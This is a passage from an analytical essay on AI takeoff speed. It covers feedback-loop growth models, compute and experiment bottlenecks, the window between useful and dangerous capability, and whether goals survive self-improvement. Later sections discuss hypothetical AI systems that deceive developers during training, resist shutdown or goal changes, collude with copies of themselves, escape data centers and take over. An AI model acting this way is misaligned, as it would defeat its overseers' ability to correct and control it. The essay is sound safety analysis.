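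The whole method is also open to doubt, because historical values of r describe human researchers, whose abilities fall within a fairly small range. A system more capable than any of them might easily find many ideas that no human could have had, and then past diminishing returns would understate its progress. The evidence on present systems points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but in the run METR checked, their progress nearly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Human contributors kept finding more, at roughly $2,500 for each one percent of extra speed. More agents of that kind would mostly have looked for improvements where few were left for them to find.

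### Adding up the feedback loops

The simple model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how strongly each step responds to the one before it. They express each response as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities around a feedback loop to find its strength. If one elasticity is close to zero, the loop is weak even if the others are large.

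For the central loop, in which better algorithms make better AI and better AI finds better algorithms, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

In the simple model the last two terms multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

They then put rough numbers into the condition, taking algorithmic efficiency and research effort as both tripling each year, so r is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation is multiplied by e (about 2.72), and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as computation. The remaining middle term is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and the condition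 holds if this is at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Almost no direct evidence exists on that term, so they estimate it from the last two years. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

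With these figures, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. A feedback loop of that strength can't sustain itself, but it still amplifies the effect of outside inputs. If the elasticities stayed constant, growth in staff and chips would produce about 2.3 times as much progress as it would without the loop.

The conclusion is also less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of threefold yearly progress in algorithms. Changing only this figure to the 2026 estimate of tenfold raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the same 9 percent exceeds. Other corrections work in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only about 4 percent per point. Research effort has also been growing faster than they assume, which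 implies a lower r for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Their calculation averages over two years in which the loop was probably getting stronger. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This evidence suggests that the loop was probably below the threshold on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but it is unclear how far below it was or where it stands now.

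### Narrow and broad capability

An AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming comparably good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which feeds back into AI research, from broad capability, which affects the wider economy. In their model, whether algorithmic progress accelerates depends on narrow capability, not broad capability. For broad capability to accelerate too, algorithmic gains must keep carrying over to it. They might not if, for example, practical skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

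They expect AI to accelerate first in narrow fields where a computer can easily check an answer, such as programming, mathematics and games. Premise 1 concerns a system that moves far beyond human level in all fields, so a system that had advanced that far only on checkable tasks would not meet it. Such a system might still be dangerous, since a program can also check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded.

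Uneven ability also makes short bursts of progress likely. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing that process needs by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by slightly less than half. Hard limits also cut progress short. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Someone watching efficiency climb during a short burst could easily mistake it for the start of a runaway. They could also mistake the start of a runaway for a short burst, because a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might find a method that lets models learn from much less data, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

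### How long each cycle takes

An improvement in AI does nothing for research until developers have tested it, trained a new system with it and put that system to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model of the feedback. He defines a reproduction number

R = χa/σ

where a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a small gain could raise research productivity by 3 percent, half of that benefit reaches the next system, and the gain makes further progress 1 percent harder. Then R is 1.5.

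If two laboratories are identical except that one has a slight lead, the lead grows from cycle to cycle when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Total capability can rise in either case. In Burtsev's basic model, more chips and staff speed up growth and damping equally, so they make progress faster without moving R across 1.

Extra resources can also speed up growth only to a limit. As research throughput becomes very high, the growth rate of the lead approaches ln(R) divided by the delay. At that limit, with R = 1.5, the lead doubles in about 10 months if the delay is six months and in about 1.7 months if it is one month. The delay slows growth in AI research much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor, but developers have strong commercial reasons to shorten it.

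Burtsev also finds that R can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. At R = 1.05 and a six-month cycle, a lead would take at least seven years to double, which is too slow to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in progress. Spending alone can also produce fast progress while R stays below 1. A steep benchmark curve is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification, and a developer who plans to stop once progress visibly speeds up might stop long after R has passed 1. Passing 1 does no harm in itself, because in the model a system just above 1 behaves almost exactly like one just below it. The danger therefore depends on how high R climbs before anyone measures it.

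He also assumes that progress gets harder without limit as an approach to AI nears its ceiling, so R eventually falls back below 1. In his example, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across many tasks, is halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence is four fifths of the way. He sets the pace so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, in line with expert surveys, and sets the delay at six months. The peak values of R below follow from his formula.

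| Recursive gain, a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

None of these gains was measured, and Burtsev says he chose them to show different kinds of behavior. Feedback shortens the second interval far more than the first because it has had longer to compound. Two people could therefore agree to within a few years on when AGI will arrive and still disagree by a decade about the timing of what follows. Even a peak R barely above 1 is enough to cut 72 years to 12. The ceiling applies to only one approach, and a scientific breakthrough could raise it and start another episode.

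Laboratories learn from one another, so AI improvement can sustain itself across several laboratories even if it can't within any one of them. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is below 1, but the pair's is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share their work freely get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three closed ones, even though the sharing group puts in a fifth less effort. A company that found its own feedback loop to be weak would therefore know little about the field as a whole.

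### Compute as a bottleneck

The most common objection to these models is that AIs doing research need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of chips does not grow, most of those researchers may be waiting for results.

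How much this matters depends on whether researchers can substitute for chips. If they can, perhaps by planning more carefully and running fewer experiments, research effort can keep growing through their work alone. If researchers and chips are complements, research effort approaches a ceiling set by the chips, and no value of r produces a runaway. In an intermediate case, each input's influence equals its share of spending. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by only 26 percent, and software progress would accelerate by itself only if r were above 3.

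In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to try to estimate how well one substitutes for the other. They found that the two are substitutes in one specification but complements in the other, which allows for experiments having to grow along with frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive and note that nobody is sure whether larger models require larger experiments.

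Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic improvements have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them over time. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, both inputs would grow together and the threshold would return to r = 1. The disagreement is then about whether the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the compute needed for models. Laboratories could probably answer this much narrower question from their own records.

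A related objection is that better algorithms may do little without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that most algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a developer has enough chips to exploit it, so with a fixed number of chips, capability would stop rising however good the research. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they expected ever larger runs and had no reason to look for others. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms and might find them.

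In practice, the number of chips is not fixed either. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can be self-sustaining even where the software loop is not. It would be slower because data centers take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. They also estimate that growth in training computation has recently added more to capability each year than algorithmic progress has. If the chip supply stopped growing, the software loop would have to make up for the lost growth in computation before it could speed up AI progress overall.

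### Experiments that take time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose which hypothesis to test but does not make the test run faster. He uses this to argue against a fast takeoff, which Bostrom defined as one lasting minutes, hours or days, in cases where the AI needs new discoveries about the physical world.

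In one model, a searcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If one hypothesis in ten is good, a perfect searcher (β = 1) always succeeds, while a searcher with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, so the perfect searcher is only about five times faster. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it never exceeds the ratio of the two β values, which here is ten. In simulations, even the perfect searcher took 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in a physical laboratory, compared with 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster.

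The ceiling of ten comes from assuming a β of 0.1 for the ordinary searcher. With a β of 0.001 it would be a thousand, and nobody knows which value describes a human scientist. A firmer limit is that total time can't fall below the number of necessary steps multiplied by the time each one takes. Luuk grants that this limit is weak in purely digital fields, and most AI research is digital. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect a superintelligence to be slowed in biology or manufacturing than to expect its arrival to be slowed.

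Digital research still includes one slow test, training a new model. Eth and Davidson count this among the main obstacles, since each generation could take months, and they answer that efficiency gains can also shorten training runs. But a developer who uses a doubling of efficiency to halve training time forgoes the more capable model that a full-length run would have produced. In Burtsev's terms, this shortens the delay but reduces the gain per cycle. Shorter cycles could still be the better choice, since cutting the delay from six months to one speeds up amplification sixfold at a given R. A takeoff within days, though, would need training runs of hours or less, or improvements that require no retraining.

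### Serial insight

Research may also depend on judgments that must be made one after another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits its total speed. If people must supply 10 percent of the work, even infinitely many AI agents can make the project at most ten times faster. In the paper's simulations, a much more capable agent cut the human effort per decision by more than half, but a task twice as long still needed about twice as much human effort.

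Liang acknowledges that this proportionality comes from the model's assumptions that a constant share of decisions is new to the AI and that people must make them. The result would fail if an AI could learn what it lacks during a task. It also doesn't cover an AI that pursues its own goals without asking anyone for a specification, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

The serial bottleneck limits the speedup to tenfold when AI can do 90 percent of the work and a hundredfold when it can do 99 percent. At 100 percent, the human limit disappears. Most of the speedup therefore comes at the end, as AI takes over the last few kinds of judgment. This bottleneck would keep progress looking moderate for years and then allow a sudden jump, which is closer to premise 1 than to a refutation of it. Progress after that would still depend on how quickly AI systems can think through steps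 that build on each other, and on the other limits above.

Published research suggests that people are still involved when AI improves AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, usually with people checking the results. Improvement was strongest where a formal proof checker or similar tool could confirm each answer, and weakest where a model judged itself. People still chose which problems were worth working on. The survey doesn't cover unpublished work at the leading laboratories, so it may be out of date for the most advanced systems.

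### What models can and cannot establish

Cunningham and colleagues use growth models to show that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, because diminishing returns or a single weak link can stop the process. Good had written that such a machine would "unquestionably" set one off. The same models show that takeoff can be fast even if research gets harder, because a large enough AI workforce can make doublings very fast even when each takes longer than the last.

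The modeler has to choose the inputs to these growth models. When a small change in r decides whether growth dies out or keeps accelerating, and published figures support values on both sides of 1, the output mostly restates the modeler's assumptions. Readers of Davidson and Houlden worried that a formal presentation could make thin evidence look stronger than it is. That worry is reasonable, although an informal argument about takeoff relies on the same guesses without stating them.

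Researchers could get better inputs for these models. Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers would now learn more from targeted experiments than from further modeling, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing. It would be easier to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The laboratories could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor, since outsiders have no data on spending on AI labor.

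On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, ten doublings of efficiency would add about 45 points to the capabilities index, nearly three times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. A growth model can estimate how long that gain would take, but even with precise inputs, it has no term for what a system could do with the added capability or for the point at which people could no longer correct it.

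## Arguments about the window between useful and dangerous capability

To judge the danger from a given rate of progress, one also has to know where the window begins and ends. It runs from a useful threshold, U, where a system becomes good enough for its stated purpose, to a danger threshold, D, where it could do irreversible harm. The time a developer has in it is

time in the window = (D − U) ÷ rate of progress

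Suppose that on an index of capability, the danger threshold D is 10 points above the usefulness threshold U. If capability rises by 15 points a year, the window between them lasts eight months. At 45 points a year, it lasts less than three months. The 10-point gap is only an example, since nobody has located either threshold on a real index. If D is below U, there is no window, because systems become dangerous before they become useful.

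Premises 1 and 2 therefore jointly determine how much time a developer has in the window. Tripling the speed of progress cuts that time by as much as shrinking the window to a third of its width.

### How long a window might last

The philosopher William MacAskill, who criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that once AI systems fully automate AI research, they will produce three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He puts the probability of much larger accelerations at 10 to 20 percent, and says he could easily change his mind. The table applies these multiples to a starting pace of 15 points a year and uses a tenfold speedup to represent the larger accelerations.

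| Pace of progress | 10-point window | 30-point window |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 8 months | 2 years |
| 3 times faster | 2.7 months | 8 months |
| 5 times faster | 1.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 10 times faster | 24 days | 2.4 months |

MacAskill thinks the book exaggerates the danger, but by his own best guess, a window that looks comfortably long at today's pace could pass in a few months. That would happen only if AI systems took over AI research before the window opened or soon after, and nobody chose to slow down.

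A short window is also easy to miss. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. In the 10-point example, an annual assessment would have about a two-in-three chance of falling inside the window at the starting pace, and about a two-in-nine chance if progress were three times faster.

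Developers would also have to stop short of D without knowing exactly where it is. If they could locate it only to within 6 points, they would have to stop 6 points below their best estimate. That would leave them 4 of the 10 points, or a little over three months at the starting pace. If their uncertainty were larger than the window, they could not safely use any of it. AI developers have no measurement comparable to Fermi's foil readings to narrow that uncertainty.

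### The case for a narrow window

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people could build an AI that is safe to use and can still solve the alignment problem for its more powerful successors. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, they argue that direct attempts at the problem usually involve understanding far more about how intelligence works and how to build it. Human scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that could complete that work would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive."

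MIRI argues that useful and dangerous abilities would arrive together because a system that completes long tasks in an unpredictable world has to anticipate obstacles, change its plans and keep going. A person who tries to switch the system off or change its goal is also an obstacle to the task. MIRI concludes that the same machinery makes the system both work and become dangerous, so developers can't remove a separate dangerous part.

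This reasoning is a stronger argument that a useful system would have a motive to resist people than that it would be able to succeed. A system could be persistent enough to spend weeks on a proof, and treat its developers as an obstacle, and still have no realistic way of defeating them. U and D are close together only if skill at alignment research also carries over to deception, computer intrusion and strategy. That seems likely if the research depends on very general reasoning, and less likely if it depends on specialized mathematics.

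In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people have to solve the alignment problem at some minimum level of difficulty. A cautious developer could choose an easier purpose and use only systems plainly too weak to do much harm, but he sees no way for "everyone" to do the same. If one company held back, its competitors could carry on unless its AI stopped them from building something dangerous. An AI that could do so against their will, perhaps by breaking into their computers, would probably also have the skills to resist its own developers.

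But an AI would not need to stop anyone by force if governments stopped them. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to restrict dangerous AI research, and they think people can negotiate one without help from a powerful AI. An AI that only produced convincing evidence of the danger might make such a treaty more likely. The argument in *AGI Ruin* is therefore strongest when political agreement has failed and one developer is trying to protect the world alone.

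MIRI also expects AI to move through the window quickly. It expects AI to pass quickly through the level of the best human scientists, as game-playing programs passed the best human players, because computers have large advantages in speed and memory and developers can often add more chips.

### Reasons to expect a wider one

How capable an AI must be to be useful depends on the task, and systems that are still safe may be easily capable of some valuable tasks. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but object that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. The objection is correct, but by accepting that AI could help with interpretability, they allow that a window may exist for at least one purpose. Seeing a problem clearly might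 also persuade a company or a government to stop. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that systems built in the near future could contribute useful ideas about alignment while being well-behaved enough not to kill anyone.

Uneven abilities could widen the window further. MIRI expects weak AI systems to be better than people at some things and worse at others, so no single index will show where either threshold is. If defeating human correction requires long-term planning, skill at deception and the ability to run operations in the world for months, an AI could become an outstanding mathematician well before it had all three. Developers could try to train it only for the work they need.

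Uneven capabilities could equally make AI dangerous before it is useful for alignment research. AI is likely to improve fastest on tasks that can be checked automatically. Breaking into computers is one of these, but nobody has a comparable check for a proposed solution to alignment. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their online material that people can't tell right proposals from wrong ones. Kraus considers this a bold claim, and it surely doesn't hold for every part of alignment research, since people can check a proof or repeat an experiment. Where it does hold, training would produce capable hackers before trustworthy alignment researchers.

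Developers could also divide the work among many limited systems, none of which could do the whole job or see all of it. How much this helps depends on whether the work can be divided. A thousand modestly capable researchers can run a thousand experiments, but they may never produce a new theory of intelligence, if alignment requires one. Many systems together may also be dangerous at a level of ability where one alone would not be. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such agents could cooperate with one another and exclude people. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. Copies of the same model are a harder case than he allows, because copies that inherited the same unintended goal would have little to disagree about.

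Finally, the danger threshold depends on an AI system's surroundings as well as its abilities. A system that could escape from a careless company might fail to escape from a careful one. Kraus examines the fictional takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. He finds several points where ordinary precautions would have made this harder. Its developers could have investigated when it began to think in a language they couldn't read. They could have guarded its files better, and biology laboratories could have had tighter security. Researchers are also studying how to use close supervision to get useful work from AI systems they don't trust.

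In the earlier example, safeguards that raised D by 5 points would lengthen the window from eight months to a year. But many safeguards also make a system less useful. An AI without internet access is harder to lose control of, but also worse at research that requires it. A safeguard therefore lengthens the window only if it raises D by more than it raises U.

One reply to MacAskill, written from MIRI's side, is that real companies do not take such precautions. People spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, and then companies hurried to connect their strongest systems to the internet. This is a good reason to expect the window to be narrower than a careful developer could make it. It also implies that the window's width depends partly on developers' choices, so better rules or habits could widen it.

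A developer could also pause inside the window. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* argues that neural networks improve predictably enough during training for developers to pause at a level that is safe but useful. It concedes that this smooth progress would probably end once a system began to direct its own learning, so developers would have to pause before then. A pause gives a developer unlimited time in the window only if its competitors also pause.

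Yudkowsky and Soares argue plausibly that no window exists for the hardest task, having an AI solve alignment by itself while nobody can check its answer. They have not shown that the same is true of smaller contributions, several of which together might help a lot.

### Continuous takeoff

If a window exists, continuous progress would at least ensure that AI passes through it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for expecting continuity. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone would build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI first. That version would already transform the economy and provide almost as much military power. The most powerful system would then arrive in a world that already contained others nearly as capable.

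Christiano stated his prediction in a form that people can check. *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even this slow takeoff would bring extraordinary change, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years.

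When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, they discussed one point under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress." This follows from Christiano's argument, because the world starts to change sooner if weaker systems already have large effects. Someone who expects a slow takeoff imagines people dealing with the first superintelligence in a world that AI has already disrupted, while someone who expects a fast takeoff imagines a fairly normal world in which one group suddenly gains an enormous advantage.

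Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect intermediate systems, since companies profit from selling them. It is weaker if one missing part accounts for most of the difference in capability. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site that AI systems might lack something such as long-term memory, then become much more capable in practice once somebody adds it. A slightly worse version of a system with good long-term memory may be one with poor memory, which could be much less capable. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent probability in 2018, according to the reply to MacAskill from MIRI's side.

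Continuity also does not determine how long the window lasts. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay, describes Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Such a takeoff would be continuous but would last only about four years.

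A smooth rise in ability does not produce a smooth change in who would win a conflict. The reply to MacAskill gives the example of a ruler who thinks a general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but on some day a coup becomes possible. The example is right about the threshold, but it leaves out what the ruler could do before then, such as watching how the general treats the soldiers he already has.

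### Whether the argument depends on speed

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that the conclusions of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depend on a fast takeoff that the book barely discusses. According to the book, humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence and will fail because it can't learn from its mistakes. Collier thinks this assumes that today's systems are too different from a superintelligence for people to learn anything useful from them, which would require a sharp break in progress. She concludes that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

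She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time there. This counts against one forecast about speed, but it does not show how AI will behave above the human range.

Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He points out that the AI systems in the book's takeover story can't improve themselves very much, which the authors chose to show that their case doesn't require an intelligence explosion. He also denies that they regard current research as useless. He considers it relevant but not enough. He compares the situation to an asteroid discovered late. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a great deal that would help deflect it, but they have only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

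Harms is right about the number of attempts. People might learn a lot from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but they would not get a second chance with a system that could succeed. Collier is wrong to infer "more than one shot" from continuous progress if a shot means an attempt to align a system that could stop humans from correcting it.

Collier's underlying concern still holds after this correction. The engineers in the asteroid example would have one attempt whether they had a month or ten years to prepare, but their odds would be much better with ten years and smaller asteroids to practice on. Speed doesn't affect whether people must succeed on the first try, but it can affect their chance of succeeding, and the book's title is a claim about likelihood.

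Yudkowsky and Soares state on their site that takeoff speed does not affect the outcome, only how soon people need to act. They write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the journey, so someone who waited for the halfway point would have had almost no time left. That is a sound reason to act early if thresholds exist. But to show that speed doesn't affect the outcome, they would also have to show that no realistic amount of extra time would be enough to align superintelligence.

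The reply to MacAskill compares alignment researchers to alchemists. Giving alchemists ten years instead of one makes them more likely to turn lead into gold, but not by much. If alignment research is like that, the speed of takeoff hardly matters. The argument therefore depends on how far researchers are from understanding the problem, and the comparison assumes that they are far from it. A field with a working method and too little time would benefit greatly from a slower takeoff.

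MacAskill's main complaint is that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He thinks the right question is whether people can align a system slightly less capable than they are, then whether people and that system together can align the next one, and so on. He calls it "misguided" to think that a gradual rise in capability has little or no value.

This approach still includes a first try, as Yudkowsky and Soares would point out, because at some stage the next system can defeat its makers. The approach changes how much that system differs from the last one people tested. Suppose there are ten stages and each has a 95 percent chance of going well. If any failure is fatal, the sequence succeeds about 60 percent of the time. If only the last three stages are past the danger threshold, and people notice and repair every failure before that, it succeeds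 about 86 percent of the time. The improvement depends entirely on noticing the early failures. A flaw that nobody detects in the fourth system could pass into the fifth and be much harder to remove by the eighth.

Adler's objection about early shutdown, that any scheme for gaining extra tries must itself work the first time, also applies to plans of this kind. The objection holds, but replacing a very hard first try with a moderately hard one would still be a real gain, and these plans may do that. Keeping a moderately capable system from copying itself out of a data center is difficult, but probably less difficult than giving a superintelligence exactly the right goals. Developers can also rehearse parts of the containment on systems that could not do lasting damage if they got out.

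### What a few extra years would be worth

In an online discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, one participant estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. The participant argued that if AI systems about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, people will face the later systems in a very different world. They could use the earlier systems for safety research and would have more experience of AI doing things that nobody intended. Another participant thought there would plausibly be at least six months to a year in which AI systems were very helpful for safety research.

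The factor of three is one person's judgment, and its effect depends on the starting estimate and on whether it divides the probability or the odds. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively soon. If takeover were equally likely, dividing a probability of 90 percent by three would give 30 percent, while dividing the equivalent odds of 9 to 1 would give 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The choice of method matters much less for someone who starts at 30 percent, since the results are 10 percent and about 12 percent. MacAskill, who puts the risk of takeover at between 1 and 10 percent, may already be assuming some time in the window.

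People on MIRI's side of the discussion answered that those who rely on a three-year window are too confident about its shape, and that such a window would not change what anyone should do. The first objection is reasonable, since all estimates of the window's length are guesses. The second is harder to accept, because if three years of careful work would cut the risk by two thirds, preparing for that work is worth a great deal, even to someone who would prefer to stop AI development altogether.

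A defender of MIRI's position in the same discussion gave a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the systems that people can safely test and the first one that could defeat them. Researchers see early signs of twelve of the changes and correctly imagine another six, which leaves six that nobody has prepared for.

The example also shows how much extra time might help. Suppose each of the six unforeseen changes has a 10 percent chance of breaking the alignment method, independently of the others. The method then has a 53 percent chance of surviving. If a slower takeoff lets researchers find and fix three of the six, that chance rises to 73 percent. If each change instead has a 50 percent chance of breaking the method, the same extra research raises the chance of survival from under 2 percent to about 12 percent. Slower progress helps in both cases, but in the second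 the method would still probably fail. People who disagree about speed are therefore partly disagreeing about how fragile alignment methods are, which researchers could investigate without knowing how fast AI will advance.

A critic in the discussion objected that new conditions don't by themselves make failure probable, a point similar to the railway bridge example. The example of the two dozen changes doesn't answer this objection, because the number of changes and the harm they do are assumptions.

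Extra time is also more useful inside the window than before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes a view associated with OpenAI, that the safest course may be for powerful AI to come soon and then improve slowly. MacAskill's view is similar, though he says he changes his mind about it. He leans toward thinking faster progress now is mildly good, because a software explosion that started earlier would have fewer chips and would not go as far. He also wants people to slow down once the explosion begins. But developers who speed up now can't be sure anyone will slow down later, and they give up years of alignment research they could have done first.

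### When a system would start to deceive

How much people could learn in the window depends on when AI systems begin secretly working against their developers. One critic in the discussion of *The Problem* saw no reason why this should begin only once a system could take over the world. If it begins earlier, there will be a period in which systems try to deceive people but can't do irreversible harm. Developers could catch some of these systems and test preventive methods on systems that were really trying to evade them. The critic also saw no reason why methods that worked throughout that period should suddenly fail once takeover became possible.

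Faster progress would also leave less time to study deception before models became dangerous. If deception began 4 points below the danger threshold in the earlier example, progress of 15 points a year would give developers a little over three months to study it. At 45 points a year they would have about one month, which may not be enough to train a new model and see whether a fix worked.

Harms considers the less favorable possibility that a system too weak to take over may never develop the habit of planning to, because it would gain nothing by doing so. The first system to put serious effort into scheming might then be the first one able to succeed, and developers would have learned nothing about scheming even after a long period of slow progress. He says nobody can predict whether this will happen.

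MIRI's own account gives some reason to expect earlier signs. In its essay, MIRI notes that the first systems to plot against their evaluators are bad at it, and warns that observers may wrongly decide the behavior is harmless. MIRI also argues that a system pursuing a goal would treat any change to that goal as an obstacle. If so, a system would have a reason to deceive its developers during training, long before it had any prospect of taking over.

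## Arguments about whether goals survive self-improvement

If a misaligned system has a motive to protect its goals from its developers, a well-aligned system has the same motive. Suppose a system wants to cure malaria, and someone proposes making it want to cure baldness instead. The change is a bad idea by the standard of its current goal, because the later system would do less about malaria. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so a system that can foresee the effects of a change has a reason to pass its goals on intact to later versions of itself and to any successor it helps build.

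If this motive were enough, developers would have to get the goals right only once. Each system would then preserve them through every later change, and premise 4, the one about complications, would be much weaker.

Evidence from humans on whether goals survive self-improvement is mixed. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, points out that people take drugs to suppress their appetite or sharpen their attention because they dislike how their drives work. But Soares, in the 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, observes that clever people want more accurate beliefs but have no wish to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. Both observations fit the rule that people change the drives that get in the way of other things they want. An AI system with conflicting goals might do the same, and a trained willingness to let people shut it down would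 interfere with nearly all its other goals.

### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

A system that wants to keep its goals still has to know whether a successor will share them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the tiling-agents problem in 2013, because a good property should repeat from one agent to the next as a tile repeats across a floor. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport define one agent as trusting another if it could modify the other but would rather not.

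Early work on the problem considered an agent that acts only on proof. Such an agent runs into trouble as follows.

1. The agent reasons in a formal system, T, and takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule.
3. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because predicting them all would take abilities that only the successor has.
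4. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever T contains a proof that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
5. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, T can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can already prove X.
6. So if T could supply the guarantee for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

This is the Löbian obstacle. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states Löb's theorem in symbols: if T proves Prov(X) → X, then T proves X. An agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. For example, if its own system is T plus an axiom that T is reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But each generation then has to give up one such axiom, so an agent that starts with fifty can approve only fifty successors in a row.

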